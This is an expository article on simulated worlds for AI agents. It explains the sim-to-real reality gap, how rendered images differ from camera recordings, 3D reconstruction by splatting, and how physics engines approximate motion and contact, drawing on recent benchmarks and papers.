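# Simulated worlds and the agents inside them: physical realism, internal consistency, and telling simulation from reality

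## What a simulated world gives an agent, and why consistency is not realism

A simulated world is an environment that a computer program calculates step by step and in which an AI system can act. Developers use such worlds to train and test robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that operate software. The reasons are mostly practical. A simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without breaking, thousands of copies of it can practise at once, and every trial can begin from exactly the same position, which no laboratory can achieve with real machines.

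An agent is the system that acts inside such a world, receiving observations and choosing actions. An observation is what reaches the agent at one step, such as a camera image, a joint angle or the text that a software tool returns. The agent's history is all its observations and actions up to a given moment, and its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions. While it is in the world, the agent can learn about it only through its history. It therefore matters whether an agent could tell from its history that a world is simulated, and whether today's systems do so when they could. An agent that takes a simulation for reality can pick up habits that fail outside it, and one that takes reality for a simulation can act as if nothing were at stake.

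### One time step

A simulated world might contain a robot arm, a table with a wooden block on it, and an overhead camera. The simulator is the program that computes the world's next state and the observations the agent receives. The state is a list of numbers giving the angle and speed of every joint and the position, orientation and velocity of the block.

The policy receives an image and the current joint angles, then outputs an action, such as a small change in each joint angle that would bring the gripper against the near side of the block. A low-level controller converts this into motor torques. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, contact and forces from written equations, then moves the state forward in short ticks. On each tick it adds up gravity and the motor torques, checks whether the gripper and block are touching, works out the contact force and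 the friction under the block, and updates speeds and positions. If the push is stronger than friction can resist, the block slides a fraction of a millimetre.

The simulator often runs more than one tick between the agent's observations. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran rigid-body scenes at 180 ticks a second and stored the state 30 times a second in *GAUGE*, a benchmark that compares simulators with motion-capture recordings of the same experiments. An agent that observed only the stored states would miss five out of every six ticks.

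The renderer then turns the scene description into an image. It places the visible surface of the block at its new position, calculates how light falls on it, and fills in the pixels that a camera viewing the scene would record. Other routines produce the joint readings, perhaps with a little artificial noise. The image and readings go back to the policy, the history grows by one action and one observation, and the loop starts again.

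The simulated block is two objects. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026), which presents a system for generating robot training scenes, lists what a simulated object needs before a robot can use it: a textured visual shape, a collision shape, physical parameters, and notes on how to handle it. The renderer draws the visual shape and the physics engine applies forces to the collision shape, but nothing guarantees that the two match. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulators usually save time by testing for contact with crude stand-ins such as spheres or convex pieces. The gripper may therefore stop just short of the visible surface or sink into it. A real block has one surface, which both reflects light and resists a finger. Mass and friction are numbers in the simulator that don't affect the image until something moves the block, so an agent that only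 watches learns much less about the physics of its world than one that pushes things.

Aljalbout and colleagues model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form. The transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action, and the observation function $O(z_t \mid s_t)$ gives the probability of an observation from the state. The agent receives $z$ but has no access to $s$, so the best it can do is keep a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and revise it as it acts and observes more.

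### Where the world comes from

Rendering and physics engines are two of the ways to produce a simulated world, and developers can use either without the other. Street scenes rendered to train a vision system may contain no mechanics, while a walking robot that senses only its joints needs mechanics but no images. Robot simulators such as MuJoCo and Gazebo offer both. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes these simulators as explicit models of the physical world, meaning that people wrote down the equations.

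The third way is a learned world model, which is trained on recordings to predict what an agent would observe next. Long and colleagues treat it chiefly as a part of the agent, used to imagine what an action would lead to. The same model can also serve as a simulator by generating another agent's surroundings frame by frame. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that current world models sample from a distribution of likely images rather than calculating how objects move. Unlike a physics engine, such a model has no line of code that sets the strength of gravity, and often it has no way to look up the mass of the block either. Of the 163 surveyed papers that built a model, six offered a way to query the state or physical parameters of objects while the model ran. The survey reports failures consistent with this design: objects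 appear or vanish without cause, geometry drifts in long sequences, and the same action has different visible consequences at different times.

Language-model agents mostly work in a different kind of world, made of files, web pages and tool outputs. The agent writes a command, and a program runs it and returns text. A test environment might contain a mailbox, a shop with a few hundred products and a folder of code with a bug to fix. Some environments run real programs on an isolated computer. In others, a second language model makes up the replies, so a file may have different contents when the agent reads it again, the same weakness that learned world models have. The real counterpart of these environments is software in actual use, where an email reaches a person and a purchase costs money, so they don't need to model physical forces such as gravity. Time steps, observations and history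 work as they do for the robot arm.

### The reality gap and its four parts

The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulation and the real setting it stands for. Aljalbout and colleagues object to the habit of treating it as a single quantity, and they define its two main components separately. For the dynamics:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

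This gap is the distance, under some metric $D$, between the simulator's outcomes and the real world's, averaged over the situations and actions that come up in the real setting. The perception gap has the same form, with observation functions in place of transition functions. Because the average covers only real situations, an error that appears only in a posture no real arm takes adds nothing to it. A policy training in the simulator may still reach that posture and exploit the error.

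The performance gap is the difference between a particular policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. It can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, a robot arm that steers by depth readings and ignores colour is unaffected if the simulated wood has the wrong grain. For this reason, Aljalbout and colleagues think successful transfer does not require a perfect simulator, which they consider unattainable anyway.

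They trace the reality gap to four sources, and the block-pushing arm would run into all of them.

- Dynamics covers how things move. Most robot simulators assume rigid links and ideal joints, while a real arm bends a little under load and has play in its gears. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip; the simulator makes do with a few contact points and a simplified friction rule. Even a good rule needs numbers, and the friction between this block and this table is hard to measure and changes with wear.
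- Perception and sensing covers what reaches the agent. Real lenses flare, cheap shutters distort fast motion, and depth cameras leave holes at the edges of objects. Many simulators replace all this with an ideal camera and some random noise of fixed strength.
- Actuation lies between the command and the movement. Simulated motors tend to deliver the torque at once and in full. Real ones lag, have dead zones near zero, and sit behind firmware whose filters the manufacturer does not disclose.
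- System design is the odds and ends of the whole set-up. Messages arrive late or get lost, and a safety mechanism may stop the arm at a virtual wall that the simulator lacks. In simulation the reward may depend on exact collision data that no real sensor supplies, and a reset can put the block down in a precise spot at a preset speed.

All four compare the simulator with something outside it. None measures whether the simulated world is internally consistent, so a simulator could do badly on all four even if the agent never observes a contradiction.

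### Looking right, behaving right, holding together

Visual realism is how closely simulated images match what a real camera would record. Physical realism is how closely simulated events match what would happen in nature. A world is internally consistent if one fixed set of rules accounts for everything observed in it, whether or not those rules are nature's.

Suppose the builder of the block-pushing scene sets gravity slightly too low and gets everything else right. A ball that rolls off the table lands a little late, a pendulum swings a little slowly, and a thrown ball travels a little too far. An agent that calculated the strength of gravity from each of these would get the same answer every time. With a good renderer, the images would also look flawless. This world has high visual realism, slightly faulty physical realism and complete internal consistency.

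A lifelike generated video might show a ball dropping next to a swinging pendulum. Each movement looks fine alone, but the ball falls as slowly as it would on the Moon, while the pendulum swings at nearly the rate it would on Earth. Under the ordinary laws of motion, no single strength of gravity produces both.

Video generators can make objects move as if each were under a different strength of gravity. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) uses as a reference two balls dropped from different heights under lunar gravity, which fall slowly but at the same rate. Most of the video generators that continued the same kind of scene made one ball fall faster than the other. Changing the playback speed cannot fix this, because it affects both balls equally. GAUGE (Wang and colleagues) reports figures for a falling ball and a pendulum.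 With one prompt setting, the generator Wan-2.2 produced a ball that accelerated at 0.064 metres per second squared, against a real value of 9.81, and a pendulum that took 1.93 seconds per swing, against 1.06. Gravity weak enough to explain the ball's motion would have slowed the pendulum far more. GAUGE does not make this comparison, and the two clips were separate, so the figures show a disagreement between two videos from one model, not a contradiction within a single scene.

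Visual quality is a poor guide to physical realism. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) found the two unrelated in an earlier generation of models. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) examined six newer generators, which all scored around 0.8 for visual quality and at most 0.42 for physics.

| World | Visual realism | Physical realism | Internal consistency |
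|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey shapes with carefully measured masses and friction | low | high | high |
| Photographic scene with gravity slightly weak everywhere | high | slightly off | high |
| Lifelike video in which ball and pendulum disagree | high | low | low |
| Cartoon game with invented rules of motion | low | low | high |
| Crude animation in which objects vanish at random | low | low | low |

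Realism and consistency are independent, except that a world that followed nature's laws exactly would also be consistent, assuming that nature is. A world that follows them only approximately can still be inconsistent. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) measured falling objects in videos from the model Cosmos-3. Their average acceleration was 8.09 metres per second squared, the closest to Earth's of the models compared, but the standard deviation from clip to clip was 11.94. The average is nearly right, but with so much variation, it is very unlikely that the objects follow any fixed law of gravity.

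### What an inhabitant can find out

An agent in the world of the mismatched ball and pendulum can detect the mismatch by comparing their motions, without knowing how strong gravity should be or how many metres a pixel represents. *Principia* is based on this idea. Two blocks of different mass, released together on identical ramps, must reach the bottom together, whatever the camera, scale or frame rate. If they arrive at different times, this comparison within the scene is enough to show that something is wrong.

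There are two objections. The first is that the mismatch may have an ordinary cause that the agent can't see. A draught, a rough patch on one ramp or a hand that let go too early would separate the blocks in any real room, so an agent that treats every discrepancy as proof of a simulation will before long mistake a real room for a simulated one. Thozhiyoor and colleagues faced the same problem when they filmed real objects for *Principia*, because small asymmetries in the set-up look exactly like violations of a physical law. They machined matching parts, used mechanical guides to release both objects at once, and heavily filtered the roughly 750 videos they recorded.

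The other, deeper objection is that balls and pendulums may simply obey different gravities in this world. We expect them to share one because of the physics we know, but an inhabitant who had never heard of Newton could write down two laws and be content. If the mismatch were the same on every trial, this objection would be hard to answer. But when the same experiment gives a different result each time, as in the Cosmos-3 clips, even the two separate laws fail. The best check from within is therefore to repeat an experiment with the same setup and the same action, and compare the results.

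In the world with weak gravity, neither repetition nor comparison will help. The agent can measure gravity as precisely as its sensors allow and learn the law completely. Several recent benchmarks test this kind of learning. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places a language-model agent in a simulated world with a hidden force law and gives it a fixed number of rounds to run experiments and test candidate laws. The agent must then submit an explanation and a working program that predicts new trajectories. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a control room that has three movable balls and ordinary mechanics, then offers fourteen more scenes that each change one law. Only someone who knows the control room can tell that a law has changed. An agent can succeed completely at such a task without finding anything that marks the law as artificial.

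That knowledge has to come from outside the world in question, and agents differ in how much of it they have. A robot policy trained in only one simulator has none, so it has no basis for treating that simulator's gravity as weak. A language model trained on physics textbooks could recognize that a value is too low, but it would also need to know where it is supposed to be, since a real room on the Moon would give low readings too. Once an agent knows what gravity to expect, detecting a difference depends on measurement. Distinguishability is how well the best available test can tell from a history which of two worlds produced it, and it depends on how far gravity is off and how much noise there is. It sets an upper limit on what an agent can detect. An actual agent may fall well below that limit, or register a difference without acting on it. Researchers look for such unused information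 with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information they carry.

Outside knowledge can also get in the way. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described imaginary worlds in everyday words to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to work out the rules, state them in usable form, predict new cases and then check their own work. In one world force was proportional to velocity ($F = mv$), so a steady push produced a steady speed rather than a steady acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, had invented laws in four domains. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the two simpler worlds and none in Decay World, where they nearly always got the direction of a change right but often got its size wrong because they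 went back to the formulas of ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own answers, they missed the mistake in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one. Their successors may do better, but any agent that meets an unfamiliar law has to keep the rules it already knows separate from the ones it observes, and these models tended to replace the observed rules with familiar ones.

### A game with invented rules and one glitch

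Video games don't fit these definitions neatly. In one platform game, the character can jump a second time in mid-air, turn around while falling and stand on clouds, all of which the designers intended. But the character can also shoot up through the ceiling by crouching against the wall in one corner of the fourth level, which they didn't intend.

The game has low physical realism. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) distinguishes a virtual world simulator, which has to follow the rules its makers specified, from a physical world model, which must also agree with observations or laws outside itself. The mid-air jump is correct by the makers' rules. It is also consistent, since it works in every level, so an inhabitant without outside knowledge would count it among the laws of motion, along with falling.

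The glitch is harder to classify because the definition of internal consistency, read literally, does not count it as a breach. The game's code is a fixed set of rules, and it produces the shot through the ceiling. But on this reading every program is consistent, even a video generator, since its trained weights are also fixed. The definition therefore has to require that the rules refer to things an inhabitant can observe and vary, and that they be much shorter than a list of everything that ever happened.

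With this restriction, consistency becomes a matter of degree. If crouching in any corner of that shape sends the character through the ceiling, the game has one more strange law and is no less consistent. If it happens in only one corner of one level, the rules need an exception for that location. If it depends on a leftover value in the computer's memory that nothing on the screen reveals, the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and no rule about corners and crouching can cover it. The restriction also limits how far one can defend a world's consistency by replying that balls and pendulums obey different gravities. One extra law does little harm, but if a world needs another for every new pair of objects, its laws become little more than a list of cases.

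This test does not depend on the designers' intentions. The designers consider the mid-air jump a feature and the ceiling shot a fault, but both appear in the same form in the character's history, and only the specification, which lies outside the game, distinguishes them. An isolated exception may even be the first sign of a better rule. Mercury's orbit departed slightly from what Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and general relativity turned out to explain the difference. An agent that finds one odd corner cannot yet tell which kind of exception it has found, so the sensible next step is to try other corners.

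## How rendered images differ from what a camera records

An agent with a camera can look for signs of a simulation before it touches anything. A camera records the light that falls on a sensor for a short time, while a renderer calculates an image from a description of a scene. The calculation may leave out some of the light, the description may put the wrong things in the scene, and the program often doesn't model the sensor at all.

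### From a scene description to pixels

A scene description lists shapes, materials and lights, and places a virtual camera among them. Most shapes are meshes, surfaces built from many small triangles. A surface's material determines how much incoming light the surface scatters in each direction. Long and colleagues explain that in physically based rendering, a material has properties such as roughness and metallicity, which keep its appearance consistent when the lighting changes.

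A pixel's brightness depends on how much light the visible point of the surface sends towards the camera. The rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986, states this amount:

$$L_o(x,\omega_o) = L_e(x,\omega_o) + \int_{\Omega} f_r(x,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(x,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

In words, the light that leaves point $x$ in direction $\omega_o$ is the light the surface emits ($L_e$) plus whatever it reflects of the light arriving ($L_i$) from every direction $\omega_i$ in the hemisphere $\Omega$ above it. The factor $f_r$ describes the material. The last factor, in which $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, reduces the contribution of light that strikes at a slant. The light a table receives from a wall depends on the same equation applied at the wall, which in turn receives some of its light from the table. For an ordinary room, no exact formula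 gives the solution, so renderers approximate it.

Rasterisation is a fast approximation. The program projects every triangle onto the image, keeps the nearest one at each pixel and colours it according to the lamps in the scene. Basic rasterisation accounts only for light that travels from a lamp to a surface and then straight to the camera, so it misses the slight pink tint that light bouncing off a red block gives a white table. Programmers approximate the missing bounces with substitutes, such as a constant glow in shaded areas or a stored picture of the surroundings for a shiny object to reflect. Shadows also need a separate calculation.

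Path tracing follows rays backwards from the camera. At each surface the program picks a new direction at random, continuing until the ray reaches a lamp or a limit on the number of bounces. It then averages many such paths for each pixel. This does produce the pink tinge, along with soft shadows and reflections of reflections. The image is grainy, however, and the grain shrinks only with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many. Random choices also seldom find some of the routes light takes, such as those through a glass of water that form a bright patch on a table.

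Both methods treat light as rays, which makes wave effects such as diffraction difficult to capture, as Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) note in *VisionSIM*, a simulator of cameras and other sensors. The equation above also assumes that the air between surfaces is clear and that light leaves a surface at the point where it entered, so fog, skin and wax need extra terms.

How much of this an agent sees depends on its simulator. In the comparison by Long and colleagues, MuJoCo, PyBullet and CoppeliaSim had basic rasterisation without physically based materials, while Isaac Sim, SAPIEN and Genesis supported ray tracing and physically based materials. The block-pushing scene could look like a diagram in one simulator and close to a photograph in another.

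### What the camera adds

Many simulators use a virtual pinhole camera, which keeps everything in focus and captures a single instant. A real lens focuses at one distance, blurs what is nearer or farther, and usually darkens the corners of the image.

A real exposure also takes time. If a block crosses the image at 1,000 pixels a second and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, the block smears over 10 pixels. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the rows one after another. If the last row starts 20 milliseconds after the first, an upright pole moving sideways at the same speed appears to lean by 20 pixels from top to bottom. If the exposure is too long, the brightest pixels fill to capacity and lose any detail in those areas.

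Camera images also contain noise. Each pixel collects electrons knocked loose by incoming light, and because photons arrive at random, the number of electrons varies from frame to frame even if nothing in the scene changes. This number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, or 1% of the mean. For a pixel in a dark corner that averages 100 electrons, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the mean.

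Electronics add their own share. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), another camera simulator, includes dark current (electrons that build up without any light), hot pixels, and read noise from measuring the charge. If $Y$ is the recorded count, $\mu$ the average number of electrons from light and dark current, and $\sigma_{\text{read}}$ the strength of the read noise, then in units of electrons

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mu + \sigma_{\text{read}}^2$$

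Read noise of 5 electrons raises the standard deviation of a bright pixel only from 100 to 100.1 electrons, but that of a dark pixel from 10 to 11.2.

In a clean render of a still scene, such as one made by rasterisation, each pixel has the same value in every frame. Path tracing produces grain, but the grain depends on how hard the light is to sample, not on how many photons a sensor would have caught, and it repeats exactly if the program starts from the same random seed.

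Adding random noise of one fixed strength, a common remedy, gets the pattern wrong because a standard deviation of 100 electrons suits the bright pixel but is ten times too large for the dark one. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise can also depend on temperature and motion and carry over from one moment to the next. A better imitation has to be based on a particular camera. *SNIC* (2025) calibrated its noise models on real cameras, using dark frames (exposures without light) to capture the noise that doesn't depend on the scene.

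In most colour cameras, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the camera has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. It then corrects the white balance, smooths away some noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. These steps spread the noise across neighbouring pixels and remove part of it, so the square-root rule describes raw sensor data better than it describes a JPEG.

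A more faithful renderer does not remove these differences. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (2026), a study of cowpea plants, calls them the image-formation gap and addresses them by adjusting images after rendering, with steps such as exposure, white balance, lens darkening and JPEG compression. Jungerman and colleagues go further and calculate what a chosen sensor would record. Their program renders a scene once, without noise, and can then apply different sensor models to the result. The absence of noise is therefore a limitation of particular simulators, and developers can correct much of it.

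### Depth cameras and lidar

Simulated depth is often the renderer's own record of the distance to each visible surface, exact to many decimal places. Real depth sensors infer distance from light and have their own kinds of error. One type emits light whose brightness rises and falls regularly, and measures how far the returning wave lags behind the emitted one. The reading restarts from zero at a distance of $c/2f$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $f$ is the frequency of the wave. At 40 megahertz that distance is 3.75 metres, so a wall 4.75 metres away can appear to be 1 metre away.

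Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. In single-photon lidar, each detector briefly stops detecting after it registers a photon, so under strong light it misses later photons and reports surfaces as too close. A reflective road sign can also scatter light inside the sensor and produce ghost points. When Jungerman and colleagues fitted their simulator to a commercial lidar and included these effects, the simulator's root-mean-square depth error on a laboratory scene fell by about 1.53 metres. They tested only one device on one scene, chosen because it produced both faults, but the result shows how inaccurate a simulated lidar can be without these effects.

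### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

A developer can film a room instead of modelling it by hand, then use a program to compute a scene that reproduces the footage. A neural radiance field represents the scene as a neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program queries the network at many points along a ray and adds up the results. The room is stored only in the network's weights, so a cup in the room is not a separate object that can be picked up and moved.

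3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large collection of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a centre, a size along three axes, an orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. The renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them from near to far and blends them:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has opacity 0.6 and the next 0.5, the first contributes 60% of the pixel's colour, the second contributes 20%, and whatever lies behind them contributes the remaining 20%. Training adjusts the blobs until the renders match the photographs.

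A scene can match the photographs and still be wrong. *ArtifactWorld* (2026) catalogues the usual faults, including floaters (blobs hanging in empty space), swollen blobs on plain surfaces, needle-like spikes that appear in close-ups, and cracks. *AD-GS* (2025) explains that floaters remain because training tends to recolour them instead of removing them. A recoloured floater blends in when viewed from the positions where the photographs were taken, but looks like a smudge in mid-air from anywhere else.

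An agent that can move its camera therefore has an advantage over one that can't, and it may only need to turn the camera in place. *Gbake* (2025) projected the same blobs onto adjoining faces of a cube around a fixed viewpoint and found that they didn't line up at the edges, probably because splatting uses an approximate projection whose error depends on the angle to the camera. This is a small breach of internal consistency, since turning a camera in place should not change where things are.

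Plain and reflective surfaces are the hardest to reconstruct because they have few details to match between photographs. In *ReVeal*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight robot workspaces with three splatting methods of different quality, then ran the same robot policies in each reconstruction and in the real workspace. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of about 25 percentage points with the weakest method and 5 points with the best, which used an extra estimate of depth.

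Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *GS-Playground*, their splatting simulator for robots, bakes the original lighting into the scene, so switching off a simulated lamp leaves its highlights on the table.

### Splatting joined to a physics engine

Blobs have no hard surface for a gripper to press against, so robot simulators pair them with meshes. *Mirage2Matter* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses splats for each object's appearance and a separately generated mesh for its collisions, then aligns the two. Because the visual and collision shapes come from different reconstruction methods, they can differ in new ways. For instance, a floater is visible but has no collision shape.

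In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) photograph the robot and its table with a printed marker of known size in view, which fixes the scale. A fitting algorithm aligns the reconstructed robot with its engineering model, and each blob is assigned to the nearest part of the arm. During a simulation, the blobs follow the parts and objects that the physics engine moves. The team weighs each object to find its mass.

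To test the result, they trained two kinds of policy, ACT and Pi0, only on recordings from a real robot, then ran them on four table-top tasks in both settings. In the success rates below, a partly completed task counts as half a success.

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | Pi0, real | Pi0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bottle on a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce on bread | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
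| Stack two cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans on a rack | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 41% | 55% | 43.5% |

Each real figure comes from 10 trials and each simulated one from 25, so most of the gaps are no bigger than the difference one real trial would make. But the policies did worse in simulation in all eight comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. The policies had learned from real camera images, so something unfamiliar in the renders may have hurt their performance, but an error in the physics could also have done so, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The simulator looks useful for ranking policies, and it is close to the real table, though a bit too hard.

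### Errors of appearance and errors of content

Everything so far concerns appearance, meaning how a given scene turns into an image. A simulation can also go wrong in its content, meaning which objects occur and how they are arranged. A photograph of a show kitchen has no errors of appearance, but it is a poor sample of kitchens in daily use because there are no crumbs, no charging cable and every chair is square to the table. A blurry scan of a family's kitchen on a weekday morning has realistic content but errors of appearance.

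An error of appearance can be visible in one frame, but most errors of content show up only in how often things occur across many scenes, because almost any single arrangement of objects could happen somewhere. GSWorld has a library of more than 40 objects, so an agent that worked through a thousand scenes built from it would keep seeing the same bottle with the same marks on its label, even if every picture of it were perfect.

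Generated scenes are more varied but less closely tied to any particular place. Gao and colleagues warn that these scenes may not match the layout, object shapes and lighting of the room where a robot will work. That may not matter for a general-purpose training set, since the robot has to cope with many rooms.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same robot policies in simulation and reality, and every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One of them, GR00T N1.7, put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts and 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so it was easier to knock out of place. Many of the larger objects were also only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size in the simulation. The gap had little to do with light or lenses, and better rendering would not have corrected the bin's mass, which is a physical error, or the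 objects' sizes, which are an error of content.

Experiments often change a scene's appearance and content together. Jia and colleagues report 18 successful real grasps out of 20 after training on splats, and none out of 20 after training with each of three conventional simulators. They attribute the difference to the visual gap. But their splats reproduced the robot's actual workplace, so the matching table and background may have helped as much as the realistic light.

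### The graphics Turing test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. McGuigan adapted the idea to images in *Graphics Turing Test* (2006). A person views and interacts with a scene that is either real or computer-generated, and the graphics pass if the person can do no better than guess which it is. McGuigan suggested having the person either operate a remote robot arm while watching a screen or sit in a vehicle with screens for windows, perhaps with a patch over one eye because stereo vision is difficult to simulate.

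The test is demanding because it is interactive, so images must be rendered in real time. McGuigan's example was a rendered film of the Parthenon, which he considered essentially indistinguishable from reality. Each frame took one processor two hours to compute, so showing 30 frames a second would require 216,000 such processors. *The Uncanny Valley in medical simulation-based training* (2025) considers photorealism already achieved for still pictures of buildings, and attributes the remaining difficulty to the computing power that real-time images require.

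People can mistake imperfect rendered images for photographs. In *Rendering Synthetic Objects into Legacy Photographs* (2019), viewers saw pairs of pictures, one real and one with rendered objects inserted, and took the wrong one for real 27% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Four computer graphics graduate students did no better, choosing the synthetic picture in 2, 3, 5 and 8 of 14 pairs. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), which used rendered objects to test image classifiers, found that most of its renders passed as photographs when people saw them alone, although differences were visible next to a matching photograph.

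A pass is evidence about human viewers, who cannot see a pixel on a screen waver by 1%, but a program can read the pixel values directly. Suppose a camera spreads 20,000 electrons over 255 brightness levels, so that a pixel with 10,000 electrons sits at about level 127 and varies by slightly more than one level. That pixel will show exactly the same level in two successive frames only about one time in five. The odds of ten such pixels all repeating exactly by chance are less than one in four million, yet in a clean render every pixel repeats. A classifier trained to detect synthetic images can combine many regularities like this.

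A render that scores well on a standard measure of image quality may still look quite different to a robot policy. In *ReVeal*, Wang and colleagues tested which measures of image similarity predicted whether robot policies would perform alike in a reconstruction and in the real workspace. SSIM, a formula meant to approximate how people judge image quality, had a correlation of only 0.229 with that agreement. Similarity according to DINOv2, a vision network of the kind that robot policies use to process images, had a correlation of 0.795. LPIPS, a measure tuned to human judgements, reached 0.600, so the results don't divide neatly between human and machine perception. All these figures come from 24 reconstructions.

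Access to exact pixel values does not make a machine reliable at telling renders from real footage. Video compression often copies an unchanged patch from one frame to the next, so real footage of a quiet room can repeat its pixels as exactly as a render does. An agent that took missing noise as proof of a simulation would misjudge such footage, and it would mistake a render for real footage if someone added realistic noise.

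## How physics engines differ from physical law, and how agents exploit the difference

The physics engine determines how simulated objects move, and it only approximates the laws of mechanics, however realistic the graphics are. It calculates motion in discrete time steps, although real motion is continuous, and it replaces equations that are slow or impossible to solve with easier ones. An agent that pushes, drops and squeezes objects encounters both kinds of error, and training can teach it to rely on either.

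### Motion in steps

Newton's laws give an object's acceleration at every instant. An engine calculates the acceleration at one instant, treats it as constant for a short time step $h$, and then calculates it again. A weight on a frictionless spring that completes one swing per second shows what can go wrong. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $x$ is its distance from the middle and $\omega = 2\pi$ per second. The simplest method, explicit Euler integration, updates position and velocity from their old values:

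$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. Putting the new values into this formula makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

With steps of 0.01 seconds, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0039. Over a hundred steps, or one second, the weight gains 48% in energy with nothing pushing it. After ten seconds it has 51 times its original energy and swings seven times as wide. On a graph of $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion follows a circle, but each Euler step moves along the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. Steps of 0.001 seconds reduce the gain to 4% in the first second but take ten times as much computing.

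Semi-implicit Euler integration differs only in calculating the new velocity first and using it to update the position. This keeps the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2x^2 - h\omega^2xv$ exactly constant. That quantity differs from twice the energy only by the last term, so with the same 0.01-second steps the energy fluctuates by about 3% but never drifts. Each swing still takes 0.016% less time than it should, so a clock built on it would gain about 0.6 seconds an hour.

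*Computation*, the chapter of MuJoCo's documentation that sets out the engine's mathematics, calls the semi-implicit method strictly better than the explicit one, which MuJoCo does not offer. More complicated mechanisms can still gain or lose energy, depending on which integration method is selected. The documentation describes a pendulum with several links that quickly blows up under two of MuJoCo's methods, loses energy under a third and conserves it well under a fourth. A lopsided object tumbling through empty space also slows down a little under the recommended method, though a real one would not.

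Time steps also cause errors in collisions. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres in a step of a hundredth of a second. If the engine checks for overlap only at the end of each step, the ball can pass through a thin board undetected. More often, the ball ends a step partly inside the board. Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, that in many engines the depth of this overlap is roughly the approach speed times the length of the step.

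### Two surfaces touching

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, state three rules for contact between rigid objects. One, the Signorini condition, forbids surfaces to pass into each other. If $\lambda_N$ is the force that presses two touching surfaces apart and $c_N$ is the speed at which they separate, then

$$0 \le \lambda_N \;\perp\; c_N \ge 0$$

The force can push but not pull, the surfaces can separate but not sink together, and the symbol $\perp$ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. Surfaces that are coming apart therefore exert no force on each other. Coulomb's law limits the sideways force of friction $\lambda_T$ to a fixed multiple of the pressing force:

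$$\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\,\lambda_N$$

A one-kilogram block on a level table with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5 resists a sideways push of up to 4.9 newtons in any direction. All the forces that the table can exert on the block, drawn as arrows, fill a cone called the friction cone. The remaining rule, maximum dissipation, makes friction act directly against the motion once the block slides.

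These rules are an idealisation, and they don't always give one answer. If a perfectly rigid table stands on four legs, its weight can divide among the legs in many ways that all keep it still. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the solver, the routine that computes the contact forces, ends up selecting among multiple solutions. For a rod sliding on rough ground, the rules have no consistent solution in some positions. Real tables and rods bend slightly, and this bending determines what happens, so an engine can depart from the rigid rules without necessarily departing from reality.

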